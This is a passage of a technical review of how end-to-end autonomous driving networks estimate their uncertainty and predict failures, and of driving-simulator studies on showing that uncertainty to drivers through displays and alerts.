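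They also made the car brake whenever the spread in speed exceeded a threshold. On one set of routes, the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for collisions and other infractions, rose from 76.4 to 78.1. Repeated runs varied by four or five points, so this could be chance. On a set with denser traffic, collisions with vehicles fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9 because the car ran out of time more often. The paper reports that the spread exceeded the threshold in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on the denser routes. That is fewer than seven frames, so unless the percentage is a misprint, the rule probably had little effect there.

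*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot arms, argues that variation among samples from one fixed model mainly reflects data uncertainty. Sampling more paths therefore wouldn't be enough to estimate model uncertainty. Engineers have to vary the network itself, for example with dropout sampling or an ensemble.

### Early tests with dropout

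Amini and colleagues used dropout sampling on more than seven hours of real driving in a Toyota Prius. They compared ordinary dropout, which switches off single units, with a version that switches off whole feature maps, the grids of numbers that each image filter produces. On a measure that penalises large errors made with low uncertainty, the feature-map version scored 1.74 and ordinary dropout scored 2.67, where lower is better. Uncertainty rose in tight turns, which were also rare in the training data. They proposed blending the network's steering with the driver's according to the uncertainty, but didn't test whether uncertainty predicted crashes.

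In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) tested this in a simulator at about 24 km/h. They built one network that output a steering angle directly and another that chose among 200 narrow ranges of angle, and ran each image through the network 128 times with dropout. They then labelled 200 images by hand according to whether the chosen angle would take the car off the road. For the first network, the variance between runs separated safe angles from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.64. For the second, mutual information, the same difference in entropies used to estimate model uncertainty in an ensemble, reached 0.77.

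Mutual information also gave some warning of crashes. It exceeded the best threshold three seconds before 73% of crashes, but also three seconds before 28% of the ordinary moments used for comparison. At that rate, an alarm set at that threshold would be on for about 17 minutes in every hour of normal driving.

The 2019 study put a simulated car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. If fewer than 60% of the sampled versions of the network gave a steering angle close to the chosen one, the car braked and called for the operator. It slowed down for less serious warnings. In unfamiliar conditions, these responses raised the share of safe runs from 0% to 90%, with a margin of error of five percentage points. In its training conditions, the car was safe without ever stopping.

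The improvement is large, but the test suited the method. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing how the uncertainty changed during approaches to the obstacle, and stopping was always a safe response. The braking rule also treats an even split between two good paths as an emergency, because only half of the sampled angles would be close to the chosen one.

### Predicting failure in current networks

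The strongest recent test is in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026). They ran three end-to-end networks in a simulator where the car's actions affected what happened next, and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They trained a small monitor to predict whether a failure would occur within two seconds, using the network's internal numbers for other road users, the road layout and the car's own plan. The table compares it with a much simpler monitor that measures how much recent plans and commands have changed. Each monitor's threshold allows false alarms in at most 5% of frames.

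| Network | AUROC, internal numbers | AUROC, changing plans | Failures caught, internal numbers | Failures caught, changing plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 72.5% | 57.3% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 71.3% | 72.3% |

The internal numbers separate risky frames from safe ones better in all three networks, but using them catches more failures in only one, UniAD. Liang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test routes, which inflates every monitor's results. With thresholds fixed beforehand, their monitor still caught 69% to 72% of failures on a new set of routes and raised false alarms in 2.7% to 6.4% of frames.

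The reported average warning times count a missed failure as zero seconds. Dividing these averages by the share of failures caught gives roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning for the failures that did trigger an alarm. At 50 km/h, that is just enough for software to stop the car in front of a stationary obstacle. A driver who needs a second and a half to reach the brake would have almost no time left. Even a false alarm rate of 5% means three minutes of alarms in an hour of trouble-free driving.

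Much of the useful information came from the car's own plan. When the researchers deleted DriveTransformer's internal numbers for the plan, the share of failures caught on the new routes fell from 68% to 41%, while deleting those for the road layout made almost no difference. This fits what Advani and colleagues found earlier, that the car's motion, route command and planned path predict VAD's errors at least as well as VAD's internal activations do.

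Advani and colleagues also tried to predict errors from how unusual the image or the scene was relative to the training data. The AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing, although the test drives probably resembled the training drives. Most of their definitions of failure compare the planned path with a human driver's. When they instead defined failure as a plan that came within a metre of another road user, both kinds of monitor scored only about 0.70. They used recorded drives, in which the planned path never affects the next image. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) warns that good results on recordings don't guarantee reliable driving, because errors accumulate once a network controls the car.

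Dropout does better at ranking whole situations by difficulty. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated episodes by uncertainty. In the least uncertain tenth, 1.0% of episodes ended in failure (a collision, leaving the road or not finishing), compared with 15.0% in the most uncertain tenth. After a simple correction, the predicted failure rates had an ECE of only 0.014. But 85% of the most uncertain episodes ended without a failure, so this kind of uncertainty is more useful for finding difficult scenes to train on than for triggering hard braking.

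### Boxes beside the path

Many end-to-end networks produce auxiliary outputs that people can inspect. Wintel and colleagues' network also learns to detect objects, estimate depth, and label the regions of the camera image and of an overhead view. These tasks help the early layers learn useful features, but the planner uses those features rather than the finished boxes. A pedestrian could therefore have little effect on the path despite being boxed, or affect it without being boxed. Similarly, the traffic drawn on a car's screen, as in Tesla's cars, doesn't prove what the steering depends on.

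In *SUPER-AD*, Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call current end-to-end planners "uncertainty-blind" and add an overhead map of where the car can drive, with an estimate of data uncertainty. Their planner uses this uncertainty to choose the path, so the map shows engineers one factor in that choice.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) erased pedestrians from images to test whether six end-to-end and VLA networks respond to them. It then checked whether each planned path would have hit the pedestrian's recorded position. At the recorded speed, erasing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. The distance a network planned to drive affected the collision rate more than whether the pedestrian was in the image. The test used recorded frames, so the networks could not correct their plans as they got closer.

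### Whether written reasons steer the car

A VLA model might output a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before its path, while other end-to-end networks give no explanation. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, so the text may not explain the path.

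In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested the link between a model's stated reason and its path. They edited each model's own reason, fed it back with the same images and measured how far the path moved. They then subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. The table gives results for three models on the same set of real driving scenes. The last column covers scenes in which the unedited text mentioned moving left or right.

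| Model | Shift after reversing or changing the decision | Shift after deleting the reason | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 10% of blanking | 26% of blanking | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matches its text, but deleting the text changes the path more than altering the text's meaning does. The match may come from the driving instruction AutoVLA also receives, since an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn. A match between text and path therefore doesn't show that one caused the other.

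The Alpamayo models went to the stated side about half the time, which is about what chance would produce. The test may partly explain this, because it checked only which side the path ended on. A car that nudges left around a truck on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. The text did affect Alpamayo-1.5, since changing the decision moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is enough to matter on a road.

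*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the reasoning text had less influence on the car's path in the two VLA models it tested. Reasoning that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene led to nearly identical paths whenever the model had camera images or the car's past motion. The paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". The text's influence depends on the model, so a manufacturer would have to test its own.

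Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path didn't always match the new text. Software could look for such mismatches while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the text describes movement relative to things in the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates. To check "pass the van on the left", the software first has to work out where the van is.

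### What engineers gain and lose without modules

The main argument for end-to-end training is that it removes the yes-or-no decisions between modules. In a modular system, a detection just below the threshold never reaches the planner, but an end-to-end network can use such weak evidence to adjust the path and slow the car slightly. Training on the final path also adjusts the early layers, so they can learn to keep whatever matters for driving. Michelmore and colleagues' 2018 paper also notes that engineers no longer have to write rules for each situation. For example, a network without labels does not need a rule like the one that made the Tempe car discard a woman's past positions whenever its label for her changed.

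An end-to-end network can do these things, but training doesn't guarantee any of them. Erasing pedestrians has only a small effect, which suggests that some current networks make little use of evidence that a modular system would at least record.

In a modular system, an engineer can change the balance between misses and false alarms by moving the threshold, but in an end-to-end network the training data and the loss function set that balance. Changing it means retraining the network or adding a separate rule. A loss function that measures distance from the recorded path penalises a one-metre error equally whether there is a hedge or a child at that spot. The cost rule for braking can't use the path probabilities directly either, because it needs the chance that a path leads to a collision, not the chance that a driver would choose it. After a crash, investigators might be unable to tell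 whether the network had missed the pedestrian or had responded too weakly.

A separate safety check can restore some control. In *AutoAgent0*'s test with the pedestrian in the lane, three monitors that didn't rely on the network's uncertainty all prevented the collision. In another test, with animals crossing the road, one of the monitors requested braking, but the software chose the network's higher-scoring plan instead, so the check must also be able to override the network. A check that looks for pedestrians in the planned path also needs their positions, which usually come from a detector with confidence scores and a threshold.

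## What drivers do when a car shows its uncertainty

A driver who sees that a pedestrian has a confidence score of 0.52 still doesn't know whether to brake, because the pedestrian might be standing behind a fence. Designers have to decide what the display should describe before they choose colours or symbols. It can show doubt about one object, such as a shape that may be a person or a bin. It can show how well the whole system is currently likely to cope, for example in thick fog. Or it can warn that the road ahead may be difficult, for example because of roadworks half a kilometre away.

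A supervising driver can rarely tell whether to take over from knowing only that the car is unsure about an object. Suppose a detector follows 30 objects on a busy street, and each has a 5% chance of a doubtful score at any moment. If the chances are independent, at least one object has a doubtful score 79% of the time, and most of these objects will be nowhere near the car's path. A warning that the system may not cope, or that the road ahead is difficult, gives the driver a reason to act, but software can't determine either from detector scores alone. It also needs information about how far the cameras can see, how the system has performed in similar conditions, or what a map shows beyond the next bend.

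Rezvani, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Trustworthy Automation*, similarly distinguish "internal awareness", the system's confidence that it can handle the situation, from "external awareness", its ability to identify what is unusual on the road. They tested displays of both kinds and got different results.

### Trust that matches the system

The usual aim of these displays is appropriate trust, or reliance that matches what the system can do. The idea comes from Lee and See (2004), who define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* that reliance is a behaviour. A driver can tell a researcher that they distrust the car and still rely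 on it enough to read messages throughout the journey.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) summarise the three properties that Lee and See look for in trust. Calibration means that the level of trust matches the system's ability, which is separate from the calibration of a network's scores. Resolution means that trust rises and falls as the system's ability changes. Specificity means that a person trusts some functions more than others, such as lane keeping more than the detection of stopped vehicles.

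Suppose a car handles 99% of difficult moments in clear weather and 81% in fog, and meets equal numbers of each. A driver who expects it to handle 90% in any weather is right on average, but this trust has no resolution, meaning it doesn't change with the car's reliability. It is 9 percentage points too low in clear weather and 9 too high in fog. A display that changes with conditions is mainly meant to improve resolution.

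An ordinary alarm can't improve resolution much because it is either on or off. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) studied likelihood alarms, which have several levels so that a person can tell a probable emergency from a possible one. The case for them depends on how people treat unreliable alarms. Faltaous and colleagues describe earlier research in which about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true.

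Suppose a system gives 100 alarms, of which 22 are real. If drivers respond to 22% of them without knowing which are real, they will respond to about five of the real ones. Now suppose the system can divide the same alarms into 20 strong ones, of which 14 are real, and 80 weak ones, of which eight are real. Drivers who respond to 70% of the strong alarms and 10% of the weak ones will respond to about 11 real ones, with no improvement in the sensors. Separate alarm levels help only if the system can distinguish strong evidence from weak and drivers can remember what each level means.

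### Showing how well the system can cope

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013), Beller, Heesen and Vollrath used a driving simulator to compare people who saw a symbol for uncertainty with people who didn't. The symbol, a schematic face that looked unsure, appeared in the instrument panel in unclear situations. The participants did other tasks while a highly automated system drove, but they had to cooperate with it to stay safe.

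When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the time until the car would hit something if neither changed speed or direction. A longer time is safer. These drivers also seemed more aware of the situation and knew more about the system's fallibility. They gave the automation higher trust ratings even though the symbol had shown them when the automation was unsure.

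Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in simulated snow, using seven bars in the instrument panel, one for each level of the car's ability. Drivers who saw the bars looked away from the road for longer and spent more time on other tasks than those who didn't, yet they took control faster when they had to. This is a good result for a system that allows drivers to look away, but at Level 2, where drivers must watch the road, the longer glances away would themselves be a problem.

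Kunze and colleagues measured a wider range of effects. They put 34 volunteers in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 113 km/h, as a Level 3 system might, while they searched for targets on a tablet. One group also saw a stylised heartbeat in the instrument panel, with its rate shown beside it. The rate was 50 beats per minute in clear air and rose to 140 as fog cut visibility to about 90 metres. Each time the rate rose, the screen turned red for half a second. Near the end of the 20-minute drive, the car approached a stopped vehicle in thick fog and issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have crashed.

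| Average result | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to take over | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Reported effort (scale of 1 to 7) | 5.53 | 3.71 |

The heartbeat group didn't clearly react faster, since the difference in takeover time could easily be chance, but they steered more gently and kept further from a collision. This suggests they had a better idea of what was around them when the takeover request came. When the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the drive and asked about the traffic, the heartbeat group got 68% of the answers right, compared with 49% for the other group.

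Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen. Drivers who weren't shown the heartbeat didn't significantly change where they looked as the fog thickened, and their trust ratings stayed about the same. In the heartbeat group, the share of time spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points when the fog was thickest, and trust fell by about 16 percentage points with each of the three steps from clear air to thick fog. The display made trust vary more with the conditions, which in Lee and See's terms gave it more resolution.

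The display also had drawbacks. Drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request, and they solved fewer tablet tasks than the other group even in clear air. They particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. Of six questions about workload, only the one on effort showed a clear difference, which was large.

Part of the benefit may have come from early notice rather than the heartbeat itself. Its rate had been at its maximum for 40 seconds before the takeover request, so the group that had it got 40 seconds to prepare, while the other group got seven. The experiment doesn't show whether a single message such as "thick fog, watch the road" would have worked as well with less effort.

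A more detailed display doesn't necessarily reduce the effort required of drivers. *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, by the same group, reports a simulator study in which drivers saw separate uncertainties for several of the system's functions. The display helped less experienced drivers most during takeovers. In interviews, participants said that the extra workload limited the benefit.

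### Pointing out the hazard

Rezvani and colleagues compared a display of the system's confidence with displays of what was wrong on the road. Ten people watched videos on a tablet while a simulator drove at 54 km/h. Five seconds before each handover, the car beeped and started a countdown. The cause of a handover was a fixed obstacle such as roadworks, a moving one such as a swerving car, or nothing in particular. Each participant tried five displays, with six handovers per display.

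The basic display showed the speed, the countdown and who was in control. A second version added a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show the system's confidence. Two others showed where a hazard was, either with a general warning sign or with a specific icon, and the last combined the face with the specific icons. The specific icons did best overall, followed by the general sign, the combined display, the face alone and the basic display.

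With moving hazards, drivers who had seen only the face braked and accelerated harder than they did with the other displays. Rezvani and colleagues also report that showing the system's uncertainty about itself made people uneasy, and they write in their abstract that it worsened experience and performance. But they ranked the face above the basic display, so the experiment doesn't establish that having a face is worse than not having one. There were only ten participants, so displays ranked next to each other could also have come out in a different order.

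The advantage of the hazard icons is easier to explain. A frown with five seconds left alerts drivers but doesn't show them where to look, so they still have to search the scene. Drivers found the reason for the handover fastest with the specific icons. But a system can show such an icon only for a hazard it has found, so it can't mark a pedestrian that its detector has missed.

A car can warn its driver about the road ahead without detecting a particular hazard. In one experiment in Lu (2020), *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, 41 drivers used a simulated car. Twelve seconds before it reached a zebra crossing, the car asked them to watch the road. If pedestrians crossed, it issued a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. The same drivers also used a version that gave only the takeover request.

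The earlier request got drivers to look at the road, and they handled the takeovers better. They also reported less workload, more trust and higher acceptance than with the takeover request alone. A car could get the position of a crossing from a detailed map, without estimating its network's confidence. The request is also reasonable when nobody crosses, since a crossing is a good place to watch the road.

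Two of Lu's other experiments help show how early a warning should come. In one, 34 people watched traffic clips lasting one to 20 seconds and then placed the surrounding cars on a diagram. Longer clips gave them a better sense of how many cars there were, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between seven and 12 seconds. In the other, 32 people chose whether to brake, swerve or do nothing. When a car ahead was coming to a stop, they chose correctly only 75% of the time, even after a nine-second clip.

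### Showing doubt about objects and paths

Showing uncertainty about one object is more useful to someone who is already driving, because they don't have to decide whether to take over. Driessen (2019) tested this with a vibrating belt in *Feeling Uncertain*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology with the Honda Research Institute. Fourteen people drove a simulator by hand at about 120 km/h through fog that limited visibility to 33 metres. When another vehicle was within nine seconds of a collision, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from.

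In a simulated tunnel, the car's sensors could detect whether a vehicle more than 33 metres away was ahead or behind, but not which lane it was in. Until the sensors identified the lane, one version of the belt did not vibrate, while another swept the vibration back and forth across the possible directions. On an open road, the sensors always identified the lane, so the belt could indicate it from the start. The comparison below covers slow vehicles ahead in the driver's own lane.

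| Signal from the belt | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|
| Silent until the lane is certain | 1.24 s |
| Sweeping while the lane is uncertain | 2.59 s |
| Precise from the start | 3.90 s |

The slow vehicles were travelling at 80 km/h, so the gap closed at about 11 metres per second. A signal that starts when the vehicle is nine seconds away therefore comes about six seconds before one that starts at 33 metres. The sweeping signal was safer because the car gave drivers incomplete information early instead of holding it back. A system that discards every detection below a threshold also holds back incomplete information.

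Drivers found the belt much less useful when they could see well. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the sweeping signal 1.37 for usefulness in the foggy tunnel but only 0.16 in rain that hardly affected their view. One participant said that a belt like this would probably tempt them to drive faster, which could cancel some of the added safety.

*AR-CP* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2024) takes its uncertainty from a real detector instead of simulating it. It uses conformal prediction to produce a set of labels that includes the right one at a chosen rate, then replaces each set with the narrowest category that covers every label in it. If the set is "car or truck", the driver sees a model of a four-wheeled vehicle overlaid on the object. The category is correct whenever the set includes the right label, so replacing the set does not lower the success rate.

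Fifteen people wore virtual-reality headsets and counted objects such as cyclists in clips of snow, heavy rain and darkness. Each person saw the clips with no help, with boxes that listed every possible label, and with the overlaid categories.

| Average score | No help | Boxes with all labels | Overlaid categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (higher is better) | 4.25 | 8.62 | 10.26 |
| Mental load (lower is better) | 15.91 | 14.20 | 12.42 |
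| Situation awareness (higher is better) | 2.10 | 4.40 | 5.37 |

Any display that marked objects in a snowstorm would probably help people count them. The experiment had no version that showed only the detector's top label, so it doesn't separate the benefit of showing uncertainty from the benefit of marking the object. The participants also didn't drive. A guaranteed category can be too broad to help. With ordinary softmax scores and a 10% error rate, the detector's sets contained an average of about six of the 11 classes. A set that large will often include both people and vehicles, and the narrowest category that covers both is "thing". A more elaborate scoring method reduced the average to 1.2 classes.

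In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tested ways to display uncertainty about vehicles' future paths. In their first online study, 280 people each watched one of 13 versions of a simulated ride. Twelve versions drew the expected paths of the car and other vehicles on the road, using different combinations of shape, colour and transparency, and one drew no paths. According to the abstract, colour conveys uncertainty best, but none of the 12 differed significantly from the version without paths in trust, perceived safety or mental workload. The support for colour comes partly from earlier research and from smaller differences among the designs.

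Their second online study used a recording of a real drive and the output of a real prediction network. The 238 viewers saw the car's own planned path, other vehicles' predicted paths, both or neither. The paths changed from blue to red as they became less certain. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 among viewers who saw the planned path and 3.41 among the rest. Every path had the uncertainty colours, so the higher trust may have come from knowing where the car would go rather than from seeing its uncertainty. One viewer said the colours made them doubt whether the car could drive.

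A person drove the car during the recording, and the researchers calculated its planned path afterwards. Viewers therefore never saw the system make a driving mistake, and it isn't clear that their extra trust was deserved. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that testing for appropriate trust would require measuring the system's ability and comparing systems with different abilities.

### Why the experiments disagree

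Most of these experiments found some benefit, but their results on trust and workload conflict. No meta-analysis seems to have combined them. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* pools 19 studies on the related question of how quickly drivers respond to takeover requests they can feel. Response time is only a partial measure of safety. In the takeover experiments that Zhang, De Winter and colleagues (2019) reviewed, drivers with more time generally took longer to respond but then drove better.

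The table shows what people said about trust alongside how they drove. Colley and colleagues report the lower trust in Helldin and colleagues' snow experiment.

| Experiment and display | Reported trust | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues, unsure face | Higher | Longer time to collision |
| Helldin and colleagues, seven bars | Lower | Faster takeover |
| Kunze and colleagues, heartbeat | Lower as fog thickened | Longer time to collision, gentler steering |
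| Rezvani and colleagues, specific hazard icons | Higher | Gentler braking and acceleration |
| Lu, request to watch the road | Higher | Better takeovers |
| Colley and colleagues, planned path | Higher | Not measured |

Driving improved whether trust went up or down, so higher trust isn't a sign that a display works. In heavy snow, a driver may need to trust the system less. The displays' designs may also explain part of the difference in trust. The unsure face appeared only in unclear situations, so drivers could feel reassured whenever it was absent. The bars were always visible, and in snow they may have constantly reminded drivers that the system could fail.

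Timing probably explains much of the difference between the heartbeat and the frowning face, since both showed doubt about the system itself. The heartbeat had been fast for 40 seconds before drivers had to take over, so they had plenty of time to study the traffic. A driver who looked up at the frown when the countdown began had only five seconds, less than the seven to 12 seconds awareness took to level off in Lu's experiment. With so little time, a display that points directly at the hazard has a clear advantage.

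Workload depended on what else people had to do. Drivers who saw a heartbeat in the instrument panel had to divide their attention between the road, the tablet and the display. Lu's drivers could ignore the system until it alerted them, and they reported less workload than before. Lu argues that displays of continuous information require constant attention and that people easily neglect them when busy. Colley and colleagues' viewers only had to watch, and the displays had no significant effect on their mental workload. This does not show that coloured paths take a real driver no effort to use.

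Most of these experiments gave people a tablet or another task, which resembles Level 3 automation, so they don't show how a display would affect Level 2 drivers, who are supposed to watch the road. A display that prompts drivers to look up is less useful if they are already watching. But many Level 2 drivers do stop paying attention, and they might benefit as much as the people with tablets.

### A calm display during a mistake

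Drivers who learn to rely on a display may watch the road less when it shows no uncertainty, which is dangerous if the network makes a confident error. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no low score, and the display may show no uncertainty while the car drives towards them. A driver who has learned to look up when the display's heartbeat quickens then gets no cue to do so.

The lidar monitor TRIM gives an idea of how often this could happen. If a designer set TRIM to flag half of the frames with a missed object and connected it to a display, the display would show no warning in about 4,300 of the 6,019 test frames. About 11% of those frames would contain a missed object, compared with 15% of all the test frames. The lack of a warning would therefore be only weak evidence that the car had detected every object.

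Several experiments suggest that drivers would treat it as stronger evidence than that. In Helldin and colleagues' study, drivers looked away for longer when they had the bars. In Rezvani and colleagues' study, participants were most absorbed in their videos when they had one of the three displays that showed hazards. The researchers attribute this to greater trust. In *Automation Transparency*, each additional 10 percentage points of trust went with about 0.6 more tablet tasks per minute. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, also found that people with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring.

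People outside the car also respond to displayed confidence. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) found that pedestrians deciding whether to cross in front of an automated vehicle viewed it more positively when it displayed higher confidence in its decision to give way. If that confidence is misplaced, the good impression could lead someone to step in front of a vehicle that doesn't give way.

However, the calm display didn't make drivers less watchful overall. Even in clear air, when the heartbeat was slowest, drivers who had it glanced at the road and instruments more often than those who didn't, and they solved fewer tablet tasks. But many of the extra glances went to the heartbeat itself, which doesn't help drivers see pedestrians. The drive also lasted only 20 minutes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up the effort for longer, particularly if the system performed well, and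 they cite earlier research in which people missed changes after watching an uncertainty display for a long time.

Defenders of these displays can also point out that, without one, a smooth ride already suggests that everything is fine. Kunze and colleagues' control group trusted the car about as much in thick fog as in clear air. A display that catches half of the failures might leave drivers better prepared than no display, depending on how much less attention they pay during the failures it misses.

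None of these experiments measured that trade-off. In the heartbeat study, the only failure came when the display showed maximum uncertainty. Faltaous and colleagues came closer. In their study, 20 participants worked on a memory task while a simulated car overtook slower traffic. A strip of lights above their tablet ran from red for low reliability to green for high. The strip stayed in its high range in some periods and its low range in others, but the car handled 70% of the encounters correctly in both, so some failures happened while the strip indicated high reliability.

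The results from that experiment are opinions, so they don't show whether participants intervened less often when the lights were green. About 90% noticed no difference in the car's performance between the periods, and there was none. Yet they said they trusted the car more when the lights were reddish, the opposite of what the colours should have conveyed. All 20 still wanted cars to show their reliability, so wanting a display is poor evidence that drivers will interpret it correctly.

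Designers could leave out signals of high confidence and show a signal only when they want the driver to pay more attention. This suits Level 2 well, because the driver has to watch the road however confident the system is and can't do anything useful with a message that all is well. At Level 3, where drivers may look away, it is more useful for them to know when the system can cope.

Removing the reassurance doesn't fully solve the problem, since drivers can learn to treat silence as a sign of safety. Driessen discusses a related difficulty with systems that stay silent when they estimate that the driver has already understood the scene. The driver can't tell whether such a system has detected no danger or has detected one and withheld the warning. The system might also be silent because it missed an object, and the driver couldn't distinguish this from the other two cases.

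### Simulated doubt and real networks

The uncertainty shown to drivers in these experiments was usually much more accurate than a real network's would be. Kunze and colleagues' heartbeat followed the simulated fog exactly, and the fog was thickest when the car needed help. Driessen's belt always had the correct distance to every vehicle, and only the lane was uncertain. The hazard icons in Rezvani and colleagues' simulator marked real hazards in the right place. The results are probably close to the best a display could achieve, because the drivers had good information.

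A real monitor might also warn drivers too late. The one that predicted failures of end-to-end networks gave less than two seconds of warning, and Lu's participants needed several times as long just to understand the surrounding traffic.

The two studies here that used real network output don't resolve this objection. Doula and colleagues' participants counted objects, and Colley and colleagues' participants watched a video, so neither group had to act on a wrong or late signal while a car was moving towards an obstacle. To find out how much of the benefit remains with a real monitor, researchers would need to connect one to the display, keep its missed failures and false alarms, and measure how people drive.

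The objection is weaker for displays that don't depend on a network's estimate of its own errors. The heartbeat in effect showed how thick the fog was, and the request to watch the road depended only on the position of a crossing. A manufacturer could base similar warnings on measured visibility, known roadworks or places where its cars have often needed help. These conditions usually last long enough to give drivers the time they need.

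Even these measurements can be wrong. Taylor and colleagues' methods couldn't reliably recognise fog from camera images alone, and a map may be out of date. A warning about conditions also wouldn't alert the driver to an unfamiliar object on a clear day, such as a deer lying in the road. Drivers still have to watch the road to notice such objects.

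## Warnings in cars on sale and what regulators ask about them

For most of a drive, cars on sale give no sign of how well their sensors are working. A warning appears only when some internal value crosses a threshold. One such warning, the degradation alert, tells the driver that sensing has become too poor to rely on. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's degradation alerts come too late or not at all.

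### How a score becomes an alert

Suppose a program in the car uses camera images to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely it is that poor visibility is impairing detection. This score changes many times a second. If a warning appeared whenever the score passed 0.7, it would flicker on and off each time the car drove through a bridge's shadow. Engineers can prevent this by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for, say, two seconds before the alert starts. They can also set a lower threshold for ending the alert, such as 0.5, so that it doesn't keep restarting when the score hovers around 0.7.

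In an invented example, a car drives towards a low sun and the program produces these scores:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A flash of sunlight between two buildings causes the peak at second 2, which triggers no alert. The score passes 0.7 again at second 5 and stays above it, so the alert starts at second 7. The minimum duration prevents a false alarm, but it also delays a real alert by two seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers 56 metres.

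An alert can escalate if the score keeps rising or the driver doesn't respond. It might start as a yellow icon, turn into a red message with a chime, and end with the car slowing down. On dashboards, yellow conventionally means caution and red means the driver should act at once. A driver who is looking at a phone won't notice either colour, so an urgent alert also needs a sound or a vibration. But a chime that often sounds for no reason irritates drivers, and they may learn to ignore it.

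How early the alert has to come depends on speed. If *v* is the speed, *a* the deceleration, *t*₁ the minimum duration and *t*₂ the time the driver needs to reach the brake, the distance the car covers before it stops is

*v* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*² / (2*a*)

After the score passes the threshold, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 152 metres before it stops, assuming a minimum duration of two seconds, a driver reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s². The score therefore has to pass the threshold at least that far from a stopped vehicle, or about 5.5 seconds before the car would reach it without braking. If the alert starts one second before impact, the driver won't brake in time.

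A second and a half is also optimistic for a driver who hasn't been watching the road. In Lu's experiment, people's sense of the surrounding traffic kept improving for seven to 12 seconds. If the driver takes seven seconds, the distance doubles to about 305 metres. Neither a person nor a camera can see a stopped vehicle that far away in thick fog, so a useful degradation alert has to respond to the fog itself, before there is an obstacle to avoid.

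### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor that catches nearly every failure can still give mostly false alarms, because failures are rare. Suppose sensing fails in 1 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other minutes. In a million minutes of driving, the monitor will catch about 95 of 100 failures and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alerts will be real.

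Someone who drives an hour a day would get about 22 false alarms and two real alerts a year. Most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so a typical driver would probably ignore both real alerts.

If *r* is the share of minutes in which sensing fails, *c* the share of failures the monitor catches and *f* the share of other minutes with a false alarm, then

share of alerts that are real = *rc* / [*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

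The table shows what happens when each of these changes.

| Situation | Failures | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 in 10,000 minutes | 95% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.01% | 41% |
| Better monitor | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 49% |
| Same monitor, thick fog | 1 in 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Same monitor, failures 25 times rarer | 1 in 250,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

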